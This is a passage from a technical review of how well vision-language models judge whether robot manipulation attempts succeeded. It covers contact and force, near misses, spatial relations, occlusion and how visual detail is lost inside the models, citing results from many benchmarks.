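Those 60 attempts include ten failed grasps, and the better judges detected most of them. Gemma's score of 0.95 means that it made three errors, so it must have detected at least seven of the ten. In its second run it made five errors, so it detected at least five. But these failures were staged, and a deliberate miss is probably a wide one. The object then stays on the table while the gripper moves away, and a judge can detect this without examining the fingers.

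The strongest evidence against a general blindness to contact comes from Chen's tests of newer models. The tests include 80 attempts at two tasks from *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), putting a colourful ring on a wooden peg and removing a power cable from its holder. Half of the attempts succeeded. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each judged 77 of the 80 correctly (96%) from only four frames of one camera. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.5% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 89%. A score of 77 out of 80 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 90% to 99%, far above any result on REASSEMBLE.

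REASSEMBLE also involves putting things on pegs and pulling plugs out, so contact alone can't explain the low scores there. But the ArmnetBench attempts were probably easier to judge. The front camera sits only about 6 centimetres up, giving it a side view of the peg, and plain cardboard surrounds the workspace. Some of the failures may also have been obvious, since the policies' success rates on these two tasks ranged from 7% to 70%. Most importantly, the judge can see at the end whether the ring is on the peg, so it doesn't have to detect when the fingers touched it.

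Another ArmnetBench task, pushing a cable into a holder, would have been a better test because success depends on pressing hard enough in the right place. But none of the seven policies achieved a clean success, so the recordings can't be used to test whether a judge would recognise one.

The difference between 0.60 and 96% could therefore come from the newer models, the easier view or a result that stays visible. Running GPT-6 Astra on the 124 REASSEMBLE actions would show how much of the difference is due to the model.

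### When the evidence is out of sight

A judge can be wrong about contact because it misreads the picture or because the picture doesn't contain the answer. *TouchBench* (Zeng, Kou and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities, although it uses videos of human hands rather than grippers. Five people each wore a head-mounted camera and a pressure-sensing glove while they handled everyday objects. A model then compared two clips and answered a question such as which bottle held more liquid. The answer was visible in clips with transparent bottles but hidden in clips with opaque ones.

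Four models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 66.4% on the visible comparisons and 49.8% on the hidden ones, where guessing gives 50%. When Zeng and colleagues compared only the properties that appear in both versions, the gap widened to 66.4% against 45.9%. The average on the hidden questions rose to 62.9% when the models also received the glove's readings as text, so the questions weren't simply too hard to understand.

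The models gave an answer even when the clips didn't show it. When Zeng and colleagues showed the same pair of such clips in both orders, each model picked the same clip both times in only 32% to 49% of cases. A judge that has to return 1 or 0 when the gripper hides the plug must also answer without seeing, and if it guesses, the guess looks like any other label.

Even on the visible comparisons, where the answer was in the picture, the models got one property in three wrong. Zeng and colleagues then trained one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, on video from four of the people and tested it on the fifth. It scored 99.5% on the visible comparisons and 67.4% on the hidden ones, where it had probably learned to use indirect signs. For example, a bundle of stretched elastic bands looks thicker when it contains more bands, even if nobody could count them. Some contact that seems invisible may leave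 similar signs.

In a second test, Zeng and colleagues asked about contact itself. They used 20 hours of video from a public collection in which people wore pressure-sensing gloves. Each question described two events from a five-second clip and asked, for instance, which one involved more force or a larger area of contact, with "about the same" as a third option. Without further training, Qwen3.5-9B and Claude Sonnet 5 each got about 57% right from the video. A simple classifier that only counted the words in the two descriptions, and never saw the video, got 59.8%. It must have relied on which kinds of action usually involve more contact, and the two models could have reached their scores the same way. After training on similar questions, Qwen3.5-9B reached 67.1% from video, so the video did contain useful information.

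### How much force can a model see?

In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) examined what models represent internally instead of asking them questions. They ran image models, video models and robot-control models on recordings with sensor measurements of the force. They left each model unchanged and trained a small linear formula to predict the force from its internal features. If the formula predicts well, the features contain information about the force.

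Tristram and colleagues counted a moment as contact if the force was at least 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a 200-gram object. On RH20T, a large collection of robot recordings, the predictions separated moments of contact from other moments with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.76. They conclude that detecting contact is easy. But a prediction based only on the average force in each task, without any video, reached 0.68, so the video added only 0.03 to 0.08.

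The amount of force was much harder to predict. Tristram and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

where *y* is the measured force at a moment of contact, *ŷ* is the predicted force and *ȳ* is the average contact force. Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. The highest value for any unmodified model was 0.17, from V-JEPA 2.1, a video model. Since √(1 − 0.17) is about 0.91, its typical error was only 9% smaller than the error from always predicting the average. On recordings of a person opening drawers and doors with a sensor-equipped gripper, most models did worse than the average.

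The beginning and end of contact were easier to detect than changes in force during it. On the drawer and door recordings, two single-image models seemed to follow the force fairly well, with correlations of about 0.4, but these fell to 0.13 and 0.18 when Tristram and colleagues counted only the moments of contact. A judge might therefore detect that a gripper has closed on an object but estimate poorly how firmly it is holding on. None of the models they compared tracked the force in an RH20T recording of a robot pressing the button of a power strip.

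These numbers don't measure how often a judge would be wrong, because Tristram and colleagues didn't ask any model whether an attempt had succeeded. A linear formula can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. They found that the pictures contain more evidence of force than most models extract. After they trained V-JEPA further on the measured forces in RH20T, its R² on new recordings from that collection rose from 0.10 to 0.23. Further training on robot videos and actions, without force measurements, didn't reliably improve R².

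## Can they tell a near miss from a success?

A robot can pick up the right object, carry it in the right direction and still fail. It may stop too soon and leave a peg a few millimetres short of full insertion. It may complete the movement but put the object slightly off target or the wrong way up. Or it may reach the goal in an unacceptable way, for example by squashing the bread it puts on a plate.

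A judge needs different evidence in each case. It has to detect a small gap to recognize the peg failure. It has to determine where the misplaced cup is relative to something else and what the instruction allows. The squashed bread is in the right place, so the judge has to check the bread's condition or what the gripper did on the way.

FailBench leaves out borderline attempts, so it probably contains fewer near misses than its size suggests. In its 50 RoboArena failures, the robot got only about a quarter or half of the way through the task, and 61 of its 67 PhAIL failures ran out of time. Experiments that ask a model which of two pictures is closer to the goal provide more direct evidence.

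### Which picture shows more progress?

Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, tested models on eight simulated kitchen tasks in which a robot moves an object, such as from a counter to a cabinet. They gave each model a description of the task and two frames, and asked which frame showed more progress. Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ROVER, a method in which a VLM divides a video into subtasks and estimates the progress within each, was right 72.1% of the time.

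The paper presents the 54.7% as Gemini's accuracy at telling success from failure. But the figure is an average over two kinds of pair, and only one kind includes a failure:

- In an order pair, both frames come from the same successful attempt, and the later frame counts as better. A judge only has to work out which came later.
- In a failure pair, one frame comes from a success and the other from a failure that began with the same scene. Both show the same moment, and the frame from the success counts as better. Here the judge has to recognise that something is going wrong.

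Sudhakar and colleagues don't give Gemini's separate scores on failure pairs and order pairs, but another of their experiments allows a rough estimate of how much of the test each kind made up. They trained one model on both kinds and another on order pairs alone. The second model, which had never seen a failure, did 26% worse on failure pairs but only 5 points worse overall (88.6% against 93.6%). If the 26% means percentage points, and the two models did equally well on order pairs, then failure pairs made up about a fifth of the test (5/26). Gemini's 54.7% would then mostly measure whether it can put frames in order. The experiment also shows that a model can learn to order the frames of successful attempts and still miss failures.

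Some failure pairs may have no visible answer. Both attempts start from the same scene, so their first frames look nearly identical, yet one counts as better. There can't be many such pairs, because the model trained on both kinds could not have reached 93.6% accuracy if it had to guess on more than about 13% of them.

Gemini's score also varied widely by task, from 70.6% (moving an object from the counter to a cabinet) to 39.8% (moving one from the counter to the stove). Guessing would score about 50%, so 39.8% suggests that Gemini relied on a misleading cue, though the low score could also be due to chance. The roughly 5,000 test pairs came from only seven successes and seven failures, so a few unusual recordings could shift the result.

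The researchers also varied the time between the two frames. When the gap was more than seven seconds, ROVER and ProgressLM, a VLM trained to estimate progress, averaged 73%. When it was between about one and five seconds, they averaged 56%. This again tests temporal order rather than failure, but it shows that these methods struggle with small visual differences, and a near miss usually differs very little from a success. The researchers give a 1-millimetre gripper misalignment as an example of a subtle failure, but they did not measure how accuracy depends on the size of the misalignment.

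The results were similar for recordings of eight tasks on real robots, where Gemini 3 averaged 55.4% and ROVER 62.9%. On the two tasks that depend directly on placement or orientation, Gemini scored 51.0% when the robot had to put a kiwi in the centre of a table and 59.6% when it had to turn a mug upright. A model that Sudhakar and colleagues trained on such recordings averaged 90% but did worst on these two tasks, at 77.8% and 76.3%. Each task had only ten test scenes, so the exact figures are uncertain.

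Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, found the same dependence on the size of the change. Their benchmark, RoboPulse, has 1,800 pairs of observations from real robots, simulators, hand-held grippers and people working with their hands. Each pair comes from a single recording, and the judge decides whether the second observation shows progress or regression. Ji and colleagues used only stretches in which progress runs in one direction, and they sorted the pairs by how much of the task separates the two observations.

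| Judge | Small step | Medium step | Large step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 67% | 77% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 80% | 85% | 85% |

For small steps, none of the three general-purpose models did much better than guessing. Robo-Dopamine, which its developers trained to estimate progress from robot recordings, was right 80% of the time, so the pictures usually contain enough information to answer correctly. The comparison may favour it somewhat, because RoboPulse measures steps in a unit that came from the work on Robo-Dopamine.

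RoboPulse doesn't test failure detection either, because none of its pairs compares a failed attempt with a successful one. A judge could order every pair correctly and still be wrong about whether the last picture shows a finished task. Neither paper tested GPT-6 or the Claude 5.5 models, which did well at judging whole attempts in Chen's tests, so these percentages may already be out of date.

### In, on, left of, in the middle

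A word such as "in" either applies or doesn't, so the last centimetre of pushing a toy into a drawer can turn a failure into a success. At the picture scale used earlier for the 2-millimetre gap, that centimetre moves the toy by only about 11 pixels. In one attempt that Gemma judged, the toy stayed at the mouth of the drawer. Gemma's written reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but never answered it, and Navasardyan and colleagues report that Gemma labelled the attempt a success.

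What separates a near miss from a success depends on the spatial relation. "On" requires one object to support the other, so a toy hovering above a towel isn't on it. "In" requires the container to enclose enough of the object. "In the middle" and "at the edge" depend on a tolerance, which instructions rarely state. "Left of" depends on the point of view. *Spa-Bench* (2026), a test of robot policies, defines left and right from the robot's point of view. A camera that faces the robot shows them reversed, so a judge that locates both objects perfectly can still give the wrong answer.

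Early models did badly even on clear cases. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) tested 18 models on 820 photographs, arranged in sets of four. Within a set, the objects stayed the same and only their relation changed, so that a mug might be on, under, left of or right of the same table. A model had to pick the right caption from four that differed only in the preposition. The best model chose correctly for 47.8% of the photographs, while guessing would give 25%. People got all of a sample of 100 right.

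Current models mostly do better than that. *SpatiaLab* (2026), a test on everyday scenes, finds that they reliably recognise simple relations between two objects but fail when they have to combine several cues, such as perspective and scale. A judge often has to do this when it looks at a cluttered table from an angle.

Jaber, Refinath and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodimentSemantic*, tested ten models on simulated robot scenes. Each scene has seven objects, including two bowls, a plate and a cabinet with a drawer. The model has to list how the objects stand in relation to one another, in entries such as "bowl, on top of, plate". With seven objects there are 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs, and the answer key gives each pair exactly one of eight relations. The score is

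$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where *P* is the share of the model's entries that are correct and *R* is the share of the correct entries that the model listed. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 0.57 from a fixed camera and 0.38 from a camera on the robot's wrist. The next best model scored 0.35 from the fixed camera. A program that listed all 42 pairs and chose at random between left, right, in front and behind would score about 0.25 at most, and six of the ten models scored below that.

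The models' answers usually included relations that occurred in the scene but assigned them to the wrong objects. For 97% of the relations in the answer key, Gemini's answer for the same frame included a relation of the same type. Qwen3-VL-8B often reversed the two objects, as in "the plate is on the bowl" when the bowl is on the plate.

Averaged over the ten models, the scores were 0.28 for left and right, 0.22 to 0.23 for in front and behind, about 0.19 for on top, below and inside, and 0.15 for contains. Low scores for on top, inside and contains would be a problem for judges, because robots spend much of their time putting things on and into other things, but the answer key is also least reliable for these relations. A program counts a bowl as "on top of" a plate if the bowl is higher and the two overlap by more than 80% in the picture, whether or not they touch. "Inside" appears in only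 one of the ten tasks, under a rule written specially for that task's drawer.

The test's pictures measure only 128 by 128 pixels, and left and right follow the simulator's axes rather than the picture. Both features probably also lower the scores, so Gemini's perception may be better than its score of 0.57 indicates.

Under the simulator's rule for horizontal relations, a tiny displacement can also change the correct answer. The rule compares how far apart two objects are along the depth axis and along the sideways axis, and only the larger distance counts. A cup 100 millimetres in front of a plate and 99 millimetres to its left is "in front of" the plate. If the cup moves 2 millimetres further left, it is "left of" the plate. A person would probably accept either description in both cases, but only one is marked correct each time.

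None of these spatial tests requires a model to judge whether an attempt succeeded. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Guardian* with BridgeData V2-Fail, one of the sources in FailBench. Like Lee and colleagues, they turned successes into failures by changing the instruction, sometimes by swapping only a preposition. A robot that correctly put a spoon to the left of a pot could then count as having failed to put it to the right. As with the robot that opened the wrong drawer, the movement looks correct and is a failure only because of the instruction.

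GPT-4o scored 0.57 on the BridgeData part of FailBench, compared with 0.76 on UR5-Fail, which Pacaud and colleagues built from a robot's own failures. The altered instructions may explain some of the gap, but UR5-Fail also shows each scene from three cameras instead of one. Half of the BridgeData failures involve the wrong object, and there is no separate score for the other half, which involve the right object in the wrong place or state.

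Judges can catch obvious misplacement. Besides the ten failed grasps, the staged RoboFAC failures include ten objects in the wrong position and ten in the wrong orientation. Gemma made only three errors on that source, so it must have caught at least 17 of these 20. But Navasardyan and colleagues found that it also missed an obvious error, passing attempts in which a bowl lay upside down throughout the recording. Gemma seems to have checked the robot's movement but not whether the bowl could hold anything.

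### When the robot reaches the goal badly

Tests of how well a model judges a robot's performance tend to mix facts, such as whether sauce dripped on the counter, with taste, such as how much a drip matters. A low score for the model therefore doesn't always indicate a perceptual error.

Guan, Zhou and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Task Success is not Enough* (2024). They collected 175 videos of household tasks, mostly showing a person using a grabber tool that resembles a robot's gripper. In the bad videos, the task succeeds but something else goes wrong. For example, the gripper might hold out scissors with the points towards the person receiving them. The researchers gave GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading VLM, up to 30 frames of each video and asked it to describe anything undesirable.

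GPT-4V found fault with almost every video, good or bad. It correctly reported a problem in 93.0% of the bad videos but correctly reported none in only 6.1% of the good ones, so its balanced accuracy was about 0.50, no better than guessing. It mentioned 69% of the problems that people had listed, but only 62% of its criticisms were valid.

When the same model compared a good and a bad video of the same task, it preferred the good one 95.6% of the time. A judge that criticises everything can't label a video on its own, but it may still find more to criticise in the worse of two. When both videos were good, or both bad, GPT-4V invented a difference and described one as perfect and the other as flawed. This would be a problem for a method such as RL-VLM-F, which relies on the VLM to report when it can't discern a difference. The reward model would be trained on the invented preferences along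 with the real ones.

Guan and colleagues also checked whether the model understood what counts as bad behaviour. They replaced the videos with written descriptions, and GPT-4 found and explained the problem in 110 of 114 cases. The descriptions made this easier, because a person had already picked out the important events. But the errors on videos also suggest a perception problem. In 262 criticisms of bad videos, the researchers counted 116 errors in which GPT-4V described something the video didn't show. When people told it which of the events it described had not happened, it passed 98.2% of the good videos.

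GPT-4V is now several generations old, and the best recent data on how well robots perform tasks come from *Eval-Actions* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). Ten experts watched recordings of real robots and graded each from 1 to 10, considering whether the task succeeded, how smoothly the robot moved, whether it visibly hit or dropped anything, and how long it took. Liu and colleagues then measured how closely other scores followed the experts' ranking, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders.

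| Score | Correlation with the experts' ranking |
|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B without special training | 0.01 |
| Success or failure only | 0.53 |
| Fixed formula for outcome, smoothness, collisions and time | 0.78 |
| Best model after special training | 0.81 |
| One expert compared with the others | 0.91 |

The experts agreed closely, so a judge had a consistent ranking to match. The correct success label accounted for only part of that ranking, as one would expect if some successes were much clumsier than others. InternVL's score of 0.01 is weak evidence about leading models, because InternVL is small and did poorly even on the easier question of success or failure, which it got right only 56.2% of the time. The only other model that Liu and colleagues tried without special training didn't return answers in a usable format.

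The trained model received a written summary of the robot's joint movements along with the pictures, so the 0.81 also doesn't show that a model can judge handling by sight. The summary describes jerky motion directly, and the fixed formula, which uses the same kind of measurements and the known outcome, does almost as well without a VLM.

Ji and colleagues tried to get at the quality of an attempt from progress estimates. A judge, in their case Robo-Dopamine, gives every frame a progress value Φ between 0 and 1. They then calculate how far the robot falls back, on average, from the best point it has reached so far:

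$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left[\max_{k \le t}\Phi(x_k) - \Phi(x_t)\right]$$

Here *x* is a frame, its subscript is the time of that frame, and *T* is the time of the last frame. A robot that advances steadily has a regret of 0, while one that drops an object and picks it up again has a higher regret. On a simulated task in which a robot hands over a microphone, successful attempts by the policy OpenVLA-OFT had an average regret of 0.0255, about ten times that of another policy, a difference that the pass-or-fail label doesn't show.

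The measure depends entirely on the judge's progress estimates, which are least reliable for small changes. It also misses some kinds of bad execution. A robot that crushes the bread while carrying it steadily to the plate may never appear to lose progress, and its regret would then be 0.

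## What do they report when the object is hidden from view?

A near miss leaves at least a small trace in the picture, but some events leave none, because the gripper, a container or another object blocks the view (occlusion), or because the event happened between two of the frames that the judge received. A careful observer then has to infer what happened from other evidence or say that it's impossible to tell.

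### Three ways to lose sight of an object

When an object is partly hidden, an observer can answer some questions about it but not others. If a mug stands behind a box with only its rim and handle showing, an observer can infer that it is a mug and that it is upright, but not whether its base is on the coaster. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its test, which is built from simulated rooms. For partly hidden objects, the test includes only questions that human reviewers could reliably answer from the visible part.

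When an object is wholly hidden, the earlier frames matter most. If a robot lowers a toy into an open drawer, withdraws an empty gripper and shuts the drawer, the toy is in the drawer. If the recording starts with the drawer already shut, or ends while the gripper still covers the toy, the right answer is "cannot tell". An empty place is also evidence, because someone who can see the whole inside of an empty bowl knows that the apple isn't in it, even without knowing where the apple is.

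When an event falls between frames, an observer may still be able to infer it if it leaves a lasting effect. A dropped cup is still on the floor in the next frame, but a gripper that brushes against a wet painting and moves on may leave nothing visible. In *The Low-Frequency Trap*, Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.6 Flash count events in 24-second synthetic videos, which it received at one frame per second. In one set, each event changed a displayed state that lasted until the next event. With up to 12 of these events, the model counted correctly in at least eight out of ten videos, as long as the events came no faster than one per second. In another set, each event was a brief blink, and the model counted correctly in fewer than eight out of ten videos even when there was only one blink.

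The two sets also looked different, so sampling may not explain the whole gap. In a third set, which showed a bouncing ball, the model counted the bounces correctly in 19.6% of the videos. Sampling four frames per second raised this to 29.3%, and choosing frames that showed each bounce raised it to 68.6%, though the model may have inferred the count from the number of chosen frames. *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026) warns that even a strong model can't reliably infer an unusual event from the frames around it.

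### The apple that never reached the bowl

In one FailBench recording, filmed with a single camera, a robot in a kitchen is supposed to put an apple in a bowl. About 63 seconds in, the apple drops out of the gripper on the way to the bowl and doesn't appear in any later frame. The bowl stays in view and empty until the end.

Gemma-4-31B labelled this attempt a success. Navasardyan and colleagues report that when the model checked its answer in its written reasoning, it wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl.

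An observer couldn't tell where the apple ended up, but the instruction only requires a judge to know whether it is in the bowl. The recording shows the apple falling and the bowl empty afterwards. Sparse sampling can't explain the error, because even if Gemma's frames had skipped the fall, every later frame would still have shown the empty bowl. Gemma reported an object that wasn't in the picture, in a case where it didn't have to guess about a hidden one.

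It's unclear how often this happens. The recording comes from REFLECT, where Gemma passed 8 of the 30 failures in the main evaluation and 11 when Navasardyan and colleagues ran it again. They don't say how many of these errors involved an invented object.

### Grapes that look held from one side

In the other case, the model judged a recording of a task called "put food in box" from six pictures, one from the start and one from the end for each of three cameras. The gripper's jaws never closed. The grapes appear to be between the jaws in the first camera's view, but the other two views plainly show them still on the table. The model wrote that "black grapes are now inside the gripper jaws" and labelled the attempt a success.

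The first picture is misleading because a photograph records the direction of an object but not its distance. Grapes lying on the table behind an open gripper can appear in the same spot as grapes held between its jaws. The two cases look different from another camera position because the line of sight is different.

This also means that the views shouldn't count as equal votes. Suppose that grapes appear to be between the jaws in every real grasp but also in one missed grasp in five. The first picture then multiplies the odds of a grasp by 5. Now suppose that grapes appear to be lying on the table in every missed grasp, and in only one real grasp in a hundred, through some confusion. A picture of that kind divides the odds by 100. If the odds were even to begin with, and the two pictures mislead independently, they become

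$$1 \times 5 \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{20}$$

or 20 to 1 against a grasp. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. One clear view of the grapes on the table should outweigh several in which they merely seem to be held.

To reason like this, a model has to recognise the same grapes in each picture and work out how the cameras are placed. In *Seeing Across Views*, Feng, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested these skills with 1,708 five-option multiple-choice questions about pictures of a robot that two or more cameras took at the same moment. GPT-5, the best model tested, answered 56.4% correctly, and people answered 91.0%. When asked to find the same object in another view, GPT-5 scored 29.0%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing, while people scored 95.0%.

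The extra view helped GPT-5, whose accuracy at comparing distances dropped by about 19 points when Feng and colleagues gave it only one view. But many models that did well on a single-picture test of spatial reasoning were still close to guessing on this multi-view test. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may match views better.

A model also has to detect when it needs another view. Zhang and colleagues placed a camera so that the smaller of two similar objects looked larger. The stronger models could often pick the most informative of five views when asked to, but they did much worse when they first had to detect that their current view was unreliable. Giving a model a better view helped more than adding depth measurements to the misleading one.

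A closer camera also does not help with every task. *MVR* (2026) uses a VLM's scores of simulated robot videos to shape the reward. Adding a wrist camera left the average success rate over ten tasks about the same (0.51, compared with 0.54 without it). The robot did better at unplugging a peg, where the contact is small and close to the gripper, and slightly worse at some tasks that mostly need large arm movements.

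### Counting behind a black box

Two controlled tests from 2025 compare models with people on still pictures. For the earlier one, Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *CAPTURE*, collected 924 photographs of objects in regular patterns, such as cans in a grid, and generated 1,250 simpler pictures of dots and squares. They covered part of each pattern with a black box. The model had to give the total number of objects, on the assumption that the pattern continued behind the box. The error for each picture is the difference between the model's count and the true count, divided by their sum, and the researchers averaged this over all the pictures. In one photograph of 19 bottle caps, GPT-4o counted 18 visible caps, added 5 for the box and answered 23, so its error was

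$$\frac{23 - 19}{23 + 19} = \frac{4}{42} \approx 9.5\%$$

Three students tried 100 photographs and 100 generated pictures. Their average error was 3.8% on the photographs and 0.9% on the generated pictures. On the same pictures, the four VLMs (GPT-4o, InternVL2, Molmo and Qwen2-VL) averaged 26.8% and 15.0%. GPT-4o had the lowest error of the four, with 14.1% and 8.4%.

Most of that gap arises because the models count poorly even when no objects are hidden. On the full set of photographs, their average error was 21.1% without the box and 27.4% with it. For GPT-4o, the box raised the error by only 1.4 points. When Pothiraj and colleagues gave three of the models the positions of the visible objects as text, the average error fell from 25.7% to 17.3%. Adding the positions of the hidden objects reduced it to 10.0%.

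The models had some trouble with the hidden part, though. A specialised program that counts only the objects visible outside the box still had a lower error than the VLMs on the 149 photographs used to compare them.

### Does the model know that something is hidden?

The later test, O-Bench, is closer to what a robot's judge needs. In *Beyond the Visible*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with photographs in which an object was fully visible and inserted a computer-generated object in front of it or nearby, so they knew exactly what was hidden. The test has 1,365 pictures and 4,588 questions of five types. They gave it to 22 models and had three volunteers answer 500 questions each.

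| Question | Guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this object partly hide that one? | 50% | 84.5% | 97.0% |
| Is this object partly hidden? | 50% | 76.7% | 96.7% |
| Which description fits the complete object? | 25% | 66.3% | 91.3% |
| What follows from the complete object (for example, how many tyres does the truck have)? | 25% | 51.1% | 84.0% |
| How much of the object is hidden? | 25% | 32.5% | 79.0% |
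| Average | 35% | 62.2% | 89.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the 22 models. The second row matters most for judging robots, and many models scored close to 50% on it. When they erred, they tended to answer that a hidden object was not hidden. Most of the open models recognised fewer than half of the partly hidden objects. If a judge mistakes a partly visible object for a complete one, nothing prompts it to check another camera or an earlier frame.

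The models were also less accurate when more of the object was hidden. Averaged over all the models, 57.3% of descriptions were correct when less than a fifth of the object was hidden, compared with 36.8% when at least two fifths was hidden. Letting three of the models reason at length before answering raised their overall scores by about five points, but they still scored far below people.

There appear to be no published scores on either test for newer general-purpose models such as GPT-6 or Claude 5.5. *Counting Through Occlusion* (2025) reused CAPTURE's photographs, but with a specialised counting model. The human scores on each test come from only three people.

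Unlike those two tests, the test by Zhang and colleagues includes questions for which the right answer is "cannot determine". They kept each simulated room the same and moved an obstacle in front of an object until less than 5% of it was visible, so that questions about its position, distance or size could no longer be answered. The eight models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, chose "cannot determine" only slightly more often as the object disappeared, and not consistently. Prompts that made them check the evidence before answering improved their answers to the unanswerable questions but made them worse at the answerable ones.

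*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark of questions about a robot's surroundings, requires the model to abstain if something hides the critical evidence. A judge that must return 1 or 0 can't abstain. In the unclear cases that Navasardyan and colleagues read, the answer was usually "success".

### What earlier frames can add

CAPTURE and O-Bench don't show where the object was before it disappeared, which is the most helpful evidence in a robot video. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) tests whether models use this evidence. In its videos, a ball goes under one of three identical cups, the cups change places, and the model has to locate the ball.

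When the cups didn't move, most models were almost always right, so they could retain a hidden object's location, at least for a few seconds. A single swap lowered their accuracy sharply, and after five swaps every model was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Two Gemini 3 models failed even when nothing moved. They often named the right cup and then described a series of swaps that weren't in the video, an error like Gemma's with the apple. When Liu and Lee asked where the ball was at the start instead of the end, the same models were nearly perfect.

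Newer models can do much better if they reason before answering. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, gave GPT-6 Sol the same five-swap test. It scored 30% with cups and 26% with cards when it answered directly, and 84% and 92% when it reasoned first. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 96% and 100% with reasoning, but only 34% when there were 16 swaps. A judge that returns its label immediately may therefore lose track of an object that the same model could have followed had it reasoned first.

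Most robot tasks are closer to a cup game without swaps. For example, an apple goes into one bowl and stays there, and it doesn't look like anything else on the table. Distinctive looks help. Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time on real recordings of cup games, but Liu and Lee found that some of the cups were transparent or easy to tell apart. On the 65 recordings with three identical, opaque cups and at least one swap, it was right 31% of the time. The scores on still pictures therefore probably understate how well a judge would do on a robot video that shows a distinctive object going into a container. They are a better guide for judges that receive only the final frame.

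RoboJev's results fit this, since its AUROC on unfamiliar laboratories dropped when it received only the final frame instead of ten. However, the ten-frame version also received final frames from any other cameras, so Chen's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier frames. It also doesn't show how many attempts ended with the object out of sight.

Earlier frames help only if they are close enough together. For objects that look the same, Liu and Lee's condition is that each object must move less than half the smallest distance between any two of them between consecutive frames. If two identical cups stand 20 centimetres apart and a robot moves one at 10 centimetres per second, the frames have to be less than a second apart. A judge that gets one frame about every four seconds, as Robometer does for a thirty-second attempt, could see both cups in every frame and still be unable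 to tell which one the robot had put the ball in.

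## Why do these errors occur?

A judge can get an attempt wrong even when its frames show the decisive detail. The model may lose the detail between the image and the answer, or it may detect that the evidence is unclear and still answer "success". There is good experimental evidence that models lose details, though little of it comes from robot videos. The evidence for a general bias toward answering "success" is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite.

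### From the picture to the visual tokens

Take again the gripper that stops 2 millimetres short of an object, a gap of about 2 pixels in the picture. Software usually resizes a picture before the model processes it. If Chen's software for RoboJev shrinks a picture from 480 pixels high to its usual 288, the gap becomes

$$2.1 \times \frac{288}{480} \approx 1.3\ \text{pixels}$$

wide, and its edges blend into the pixels beside it. Nothing later in the model can restore what the resizing removed, but nobody knows how many wrong labels this causes.

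The model then divides the picture into small squares, called patches, and converts each into a list of numbers. A neural network called the vision encoder combines information from different patches. It outputs visual tokens, each a list of numbers for one small area of the picture. The language model that writes the answer takes these tokens as input.

In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a recent VLM, fine detail survives the division into patches but fades in the encoder. *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traced fine stripes through these steps, measuring how many light-dark pairs fit into the area of one token. Just after the division into patches, a simple linear formula could recover patterns with more than 16 pairs per token. From the encoder's final tokens, it could recover them only up to 0.77 pairs per token. At eight pairs per token, the final tokens kept about 45% of the pattern's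 strength.

Suppose a token covers 32 by 32 pixels. The 2-pixel gap at the gripper is then about as fine as stripes 2 pixels wide, which repeat every 4 pixels, so eight pairs fit into the token. The comparison is rough because a single gap isn't a repeating pattern and because, as in the tests of force, a linear formula may miss some of the information.

The position of a detail within a token's area also matters. When Zhan and colleagues moved a pattern from the centre of a token's area to its edge, the numbers representing the pattern changed sharply, and the encoder corrected only part of this change. A gripper crosses many such edges as it moves, so a model may register the same gap better in one frame than in the next.

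### Details that reach the language model but not the answer

The best-known evidence of a later loss comes from models that are now long out of date. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two Claude models on seven kinds of simple visual task, such as deciding whether two circles overlap or counting how often two lines cross. The models averaged 58%, compared with 24% for guessing. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. Most models did much better when the shapes were farther apart.

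To find out where the models went wrong, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5. Without changing the models, they trained simple classifiers to answer the circle and line questions from the encoder's features, both before and after the projection layer, which converts the features into a form the language model can use. Every classifier was right at least 99.4% of the time. The models themselves answered 73% and 84% of the circle questions correctly, but only 33% and 38% of the line questions, where guessing gives 33%. The information needed to answer the questions therefore reached the language model, which still gave wrong answers.

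This result also weakens an explanation the same researchers propose, that models miss details because the encoder processes the picture without using the question. In these two models, features computed without the question were good enough.

However, the classifiers had an advantage over the language model. The one for circles learned from 8,880 examples of a single question, whereas the language model had to work out from a sentence which features mattered. A classifier trained only on circles that were clearly apart or clearly overlapping did badly on close cases. The features evidently contain information about the gap between the circles, but not in a form that every model can use.

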